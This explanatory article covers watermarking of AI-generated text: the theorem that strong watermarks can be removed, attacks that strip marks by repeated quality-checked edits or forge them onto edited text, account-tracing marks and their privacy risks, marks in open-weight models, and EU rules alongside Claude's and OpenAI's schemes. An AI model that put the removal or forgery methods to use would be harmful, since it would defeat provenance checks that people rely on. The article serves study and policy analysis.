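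The impossibility argument starts from the idea that a cheating student can use any essay that would get the same grade, not just a paraphrase of the original. So the attacker makes a small change to the watermarked text, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, tries another if it has, and repeats.

The attack works only if the attacker can judge quality. Barak (2023), who co-authored the result, suggests in his talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* that the attacker ask the watermarked model itself to grade the essay, since checking work is usually easier than producing it. That seems reasonable for schoolwork, but less so for a legal brief or a medical summary, where a grader may miss an invented citation or a wrong dose and the attacker would then keep the edit that introduced it.

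The attack also assumes that small changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A weak open model can make these changes by filling in blanked-out words, and if most of its suggestions are bad, the attack only takes longer. The assumption fails when an answer can take only one form, but no scheme can watermark such an answer anyway. The assumption is less certain for text that allows limited variation, such as computer code. Renaming a variable in one place usually breaks a program, so the attacker has to coordinate several changes at once.

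Finally, a chain of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other without passing through bad ones. This is the hardest premise to check. Every path from a good essay for the death penalty to a good one against it may pass through muddled essays. Zhang and colleagues reply that the attacker can ignore good answers that the model would hardly ever give, but a model could easily write either of these. The theorem also measures the length of the attack by the number of steps needed to remove all connection to the starting text, and nobody has a useful bound on that number for real prose. A real attacker may not need the whole premise, though, because the watermark can fade long before that connection is gone.

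If the premises hold, then after enough steps the result depends only on how the attacker changes and judges text, not on the text the attacker started with. Neither the changes nor the judgments involve the key, so the detector flags the result no more often than its false-positive rate ε allows. The limit on false positives that protects innocent writers therefore also lets the attacker escape. The main version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, or 45% if ε is 10%. The rate is halved because the premises need to hold only for answers of at least median quality. If they hold for nearly all answers, the rate approaches 1 − ε.

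In experiments on 2023 models, the attack pushed the average scores of three text watermarks and two image watermarks below the usual detection threshold. Quality fell only slightly, as measured by GPT-4. None of the five watermarks was based on pseudorandom codes.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker. In their thought experiment, a user adds arbitrary conditions to a request, such as a numerical property of the text, until only one good answer is left. A model that could meet the conditions would then have no freedom to hide a mark. Models in 2023 couldn't meet even simple numerical conditions.

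### Replies to the theorem

In the December 2025 paper, Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem, agree that no watermark can resist every removal strategy, and therefore consider only restricted attackers, such as those who make a limited number of edits. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* already discussed the theorem in 2024, and *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) similarly acknowledges that its watermark can't resist anyone able to train an unmarked model.

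Barak does not regard the theorem as the end of watermarking either. In the same talk he said that people usually have strong watermarking in mind, but that weak watermarks can still be useful for several purposes. Zhang and colleagues name some of the same uses as Christ and co-authors, including filtering training data, though they expect a weak mark only to make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. The two groups therefore agree on the mathematics and largely on the uses. Neither theorem settles how much effort a removal attack must take before most students or propagandists give up, which depends on the tools they have.

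Aaronson asks whether a watermark could be placed in the ideas of a text, where it might survive translation and paraphrase. He doesn't know how to define this precisely. Image watermarks come somewhat closer, since the code can be placed in the generator's internal description of the picture instead of in the pixels. In an essay, the mark might lie in which examples the model picks and the order in which it makes its points. A translator would keep both, but the attack of Zhang and colleagues could alter them, because it can change the meaning as long as the grade stays the same. A mark in the ideas could survive that attack only if their last premise fails, so that small changes can't lead from one good line of argument to another. It would also have much less room than a mark in the wording, because an essay contains far fewer choices of argument than choices of words.

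## Forgery, tracing users, open-weight models and legal duties to mark

A cheating student needs to get rid of a watermark, but someone trying to embarrass an AI company needs the watermark to be on text that the company's model never wrote.

### Altered text with a genuine mark

Suppose a chatbot gives 300 words of advice about two medicines, including the sentence "Do not take them together." A forger deletes "not" and publishes the result as the chatbot's answer. Almost every marked word is still there, so a detector that tolerates editing will flag the text, and the company will appear to be at fault. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the company's software used the key to choose the other 299 words. A watermark that survives more editing also lets a forger change more of the text.

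Researchers have also partly learned which words some red–green schemes favor by studying large samples of marked text, and used them to write new text that the detector accepts as marked. Undetectability rules out learning the key this way, but it doesn't stop anyone from editing a genuine answer.

Zhao and colleagues call a watermark unforgeable if, for every efficient forger,

Pr[Attribute(x) = true and x ∉ Q] ≤ negl(λ),

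where x is the text the forger produces and Q is the set of answers the forger got from the watermarked model. Attribute is their strict test for blaming a model. It must reject even an answer with one corrected typo, since the corrected version isn't in Q, so it has to be separate from the tolerant detector, though both can run on the same marked text. Zhao and colleagues also mention a looser definition, under which a forgery counts only if it is dissimilar to everything the model wrote. That would not help the company in the example, because the text without "not" is very similar to the original.

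A digital signature can provide the strict guarantee. The operator keeps a private key for signing and publishes a public key that can only check signatures. After the model writes an opening passage, the software signs it and chooses the next words so that they encode the signature's bits. Anyone with the public key can recover those bits and check them against the opening. A forger who changes the opening can't produce a matching signature.

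This requires longer text and makes the watermark less robust. A common type of signature has 512 bits, and realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, so even a perfect encoding would take more than 500 words. Changing one word of the opening invalidates the signature. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues wrote that existing schemes of this kind lacked either strong robustness or practical efficiency, and left open whether a scheme could have both.

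Operators can also forge watermarks. With many schemes, a company could take a picture that a person drew and construct a key under which the picture seems to carry the company's watermark. Revealing the key would look like proof that the company's model made the picture. For some schemes, Zhao and colleagues suggest the simple fix of making the company publish a commitment to its key in advance.

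Signatures let outsiders check who is responsible for a text, but outsiders may also want to run the detector that tolerates edits. With earlier pseudorandom codes, the operator had to keep the detection key secret, and everyone else had to trust the operator's answer. Christ and colleagues argue that their December 2025 code solves this problem because its resistance to edits doesn't depend on a secret key. Anyone could then check for a watermark without gaining an easier way to remove it.

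Publishing the key would make forgery easy, however, because the key that undoes the code's scrambling can also apply it to new text. Christ and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and cite earlier designs, one of them by Christ and Gunn, that resist forgery even by people with the detection key. But those designs lack the new code's protection against editors who hold the key, so an operator who publishes a detector must decide whether forgery or such editing is the greater concern.

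### Linking text to an account

Finding a watermark may do little to stop a repeat offender. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach give the example of a bot that runs romance scams. Its victims won't check for watermarks, and if one platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. If the watermark identified the account that generated the text, the model's operator could close the account or the police could find its owner.

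Giving every account its own key could trace a text to a user, but the detector would have to try every key. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when Cohen and colleagues wrote. Even if each key wrongly matched only one text in a million, an unrelated text would match about 180 accounts.

They number the accounts in binary instead. For 180 million accounts, each number has 28 bits. The operator creates two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, which makes 56 keys. The software marks the text with the 28 keys that represent the account's number. It can do this using the 2023 scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which works in blocks. The detector tries all 56 keys and reads the number from those that match.

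One intact block is still enough to show that the model was involved. Tracing the text to a user takes much more text, because a block marked with one key carries only one bit. Identifying one account among 180 million therefore takes at least 28 blocks, or 5,600 tokens if each block is 200 tokens long. The theorem requires even more, because the number of blocks grows with the number of bits times the security parameter λ.

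Several users may also combine their answers to hide who wrote the text. Film distributors face the same problem when they send marked copies to reviewers, who could splice scenes from different copies before leaking the film. They can use fingerprinting codes, which choose the marks so that any splice still points to at least one of the guilty reviewers and to no innocent one. Cohen and colleagues use these codes to number the accounts. For n accounts and up to c colluders, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to

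c² · log²(c) · log(n) · λ.

Going from two colluders to ten multiplies this by about 276, but doubling the number of accounts adds only one bit to the logarithm. The scheme can therefore serve a huge user base but works poorly against large groups of colluders, and it is not guaranteed to identify more than one member of a group.

The trace also leads to whoever generated the text, who may not be the person who published it. Someone could insert false claims between the paragraphs of a colleague's long marked report, and the trace would still lead to the colleague.

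Zhao and colleagues warn that watermarks that identify users threaten privacy. If an image generator hides a user's ID in each picture, anyone with the detector can link that user to an anonymous social media account that posts one. Organizations have already traced leaked emails by sending each recipient a slightly different version. An undetectable watermark would make this tracking provably imperceptible. The risk is greater for images than for text, because practical text watermarks usually carry only a few bits.

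### A mark inside the model

All these schemes put the mark in the sampling software, which users of an open-weight model can change. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Raykova therefore put the mark in the model's parameters.

The last layer of a language model computes a raw score for each token. This score can include a bias, an amount that is the same for every prompt. The watermark adds a random number to each token's bias, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and the list of these numbers is the key. With ε = 0.5, a number one standard deviation above zero multiplies the token's sampling weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The sum averages zero for unrelated text and tends to be positive for text the model generated.

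This method gives up undetectability, because the model now always favors the same words. The proof also has to limit what an attacker knows. It assumes that, as far as the attacker can tell, the original biases follow a bell curve centered on the marked ones, so the attacker doesn't know which direction leads back to the originals. The space has one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, so a guessed direction is almost certain to be nearly useless. Removing the mark then takes a change nearly √n times larger than the one that added it, where n is the vocabulary size, and a change that large should ruin the model. The theorem about detecting the mark in text also assumes that the attacker alters only the last-layer biases.

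The 2024 experiments used OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two small models that Meta released in 2022. For answers of about 300 tokens from the smaller model, the detector identified at least 80% of marked texts once ε reached 0.5. For the larger model, the team simulated an attack by adding more random noise to the biases. When the noise was as large as the watermark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, the detector still identified at least half of the texts, but their quality score fell to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model.

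These results exclude answers with fewer than 20 distinct tokens, and the theorem gives little assurance for answers that short. Even at 100 distinct tokens, more than most of the test answers had, it guarantees only that the detector misses at most 44% of marked texts when ε = 0.3.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested the scheme on a newer model, Llama 2-7B, and found a more basic problem. No prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the developer must add them, and a user can remove them. Because the attacker knows the original biases were all zero, the proof's main assumption fails.

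They also tested how well the watermark can be detected when users leave the biases in place but modify the model for ordinary reasons. The table shows the share of 200-token texts detected, with the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked texts. GaussMark, a related method, adds the noise to parameters the model already has.

| Change to the model | Scheme of Christ and co-authors | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
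| None | 98% | 99% |
| Storing parameters with 4 bits each | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Averaging halfway with the unmarked model | 93% | 68% |
| 500 steps of training on web text | 24% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 23% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of training on mathematics | 51% | 66% |

The last three rows matter most, because people often download open models to train them further, which can remove the mark even if they aren't trying to. Forgery matters less for open models. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, anyone who has the model can get it to write harmful text with a genuine mark, so the mark is weak evidence about the developer's conduct.

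Later methods do somewhat better. *OpenMarkX* (2025) trains the signal into the model and reports detecting 70% of texts after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best alternatives tested. *MarkTune* (2025) trains models to carry GaussMark's signal with less loss of quality. *OpenStamp* (2026) changes the weights of the last layer instead of its biases, so there is no extra part to switch off. It reports better resistance to paraphrasing and further training, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work, so it does not yet offer the calculable error rate that made watermarks attractive.

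### The EU's rules for text

Zhao and colleagues want watermarking laws to fit what the technology can do and to allow for differences between schemes. The EU's AI Act is the largest test of this so far. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable and detectable way. The European Commission published its guidelines on the article less than two weeks earlier, on July 20, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another law firm, Sidley, says systems already on the market got extra time to comply with the marking rule. *EU AI Act Article 50*, a guide by the software vendor Opper, lists the deadline for those systems as December 2, 2026, and the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

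The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, which allows for answers too predictable to watermark. A voluntary Code of Practice from June 2026 adds detail, and its signatories also commit to providing detectors. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, count about 190 signatories by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

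For text, the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. That is far below the 3,100 or so at which the guarantee for the 2023 scheme begins, so providers have to rely on detectors with looser cutoffs. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector, when set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but only about 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

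In a May study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) called existing techniques promising. Its criteria include resistance to editing, how hard a mark is to learn and forge, and whether one detection method could work for every provider. Providers are furthest from meeting the last criterion. Each company has its own key, so someone checking an essay would have to use several detectors, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, independently, about 4.9% of human texts will be flagged by at least one.

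The marking rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models. The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to the marking requirements in Article 50, but no published method keeps a mark reliably detectable after users have trained a model further.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detector, but it does not cover text. A later law, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. Leaving out text fits the technology better, since images have far more room for a mark than text does, but it means the act does not address essays or written propaganda.

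### Claude's watermark

Anthropic explained its response to the EU rules in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026). Its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, not one of Christ's schemes. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding few tokens to assign each candidate a number. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. In the simplest version, with two candidates and numbers of 0 or 1, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time if the candidates differ, compared with half the time for the chosen token in unmarked text.

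SynthID-Text has a gentler setting that leaves the distribution of any single answer unchanged. With a fixed key, however, repeated answers to one prompt become more alike, so the method doesn't meet Christ's definition of undetectability. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on two open-weight models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, one model lost three points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance on code from either model.

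Anthropic says the watermark carries no information about users and cannot be traced to a person, organization or chat. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company can check this. An operator could secretly give each customer a separate key and identify a text's source by checking which key matches. That would be slow for hundreds of millions of accounts but practical for a few thousand business customers. Only an audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys could show whether its claim is true.

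Anthropic also states that the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, a distinction that Christ and colleagues had already questioned in their slides. The mark's strength depends on how many words the model chose. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it copies most of the words with near certainty, and the few corrections may leave too weak a signal to detect. If it translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though a person supplied all the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) highlights the resulting risk that text will look AI-generated when a person used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it.

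The law draws roughly this line. According to Opper's guide, features that only edit or assist usually need no marking. But a general chatbot uses the same sampling software to write and to edit, and its watermark doesn't record which the user asked for. A teacher who finds the mark still has to ask the student what Claude did. Nemecek and colleagues add that the real rate of such misattributions is unknown.

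By early December 2026, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many of its older models, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a user changes the sampling settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it to one region.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. In October it let API users opt in to watermarking, and Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that the company would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Its method, textGrain, combines elements of the red–green approach with Aaronson's. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the method preserves the model's token probabilities and reduces repetition but has a weaker signal. Search Engine Journal reports that Google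 marks text from the Gemini app and website with SynthID.

Public detectors are much more common for other media than for text. OpenAI offers public tools for its images and audio, but it says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that researchers will get access to its text detector first. Anthropic's public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads signed file records and does not check text. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and some businesses with legal duties of their own.

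There are technical reasons for this caution. Anyone with the key to such a watermark could forge it, and even if the detector hides the key, a patient user can edit a text until it passes. But restricting access also makes mistakes harder to catch. A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, while a student it accuses has no comparable way to repeat the test.
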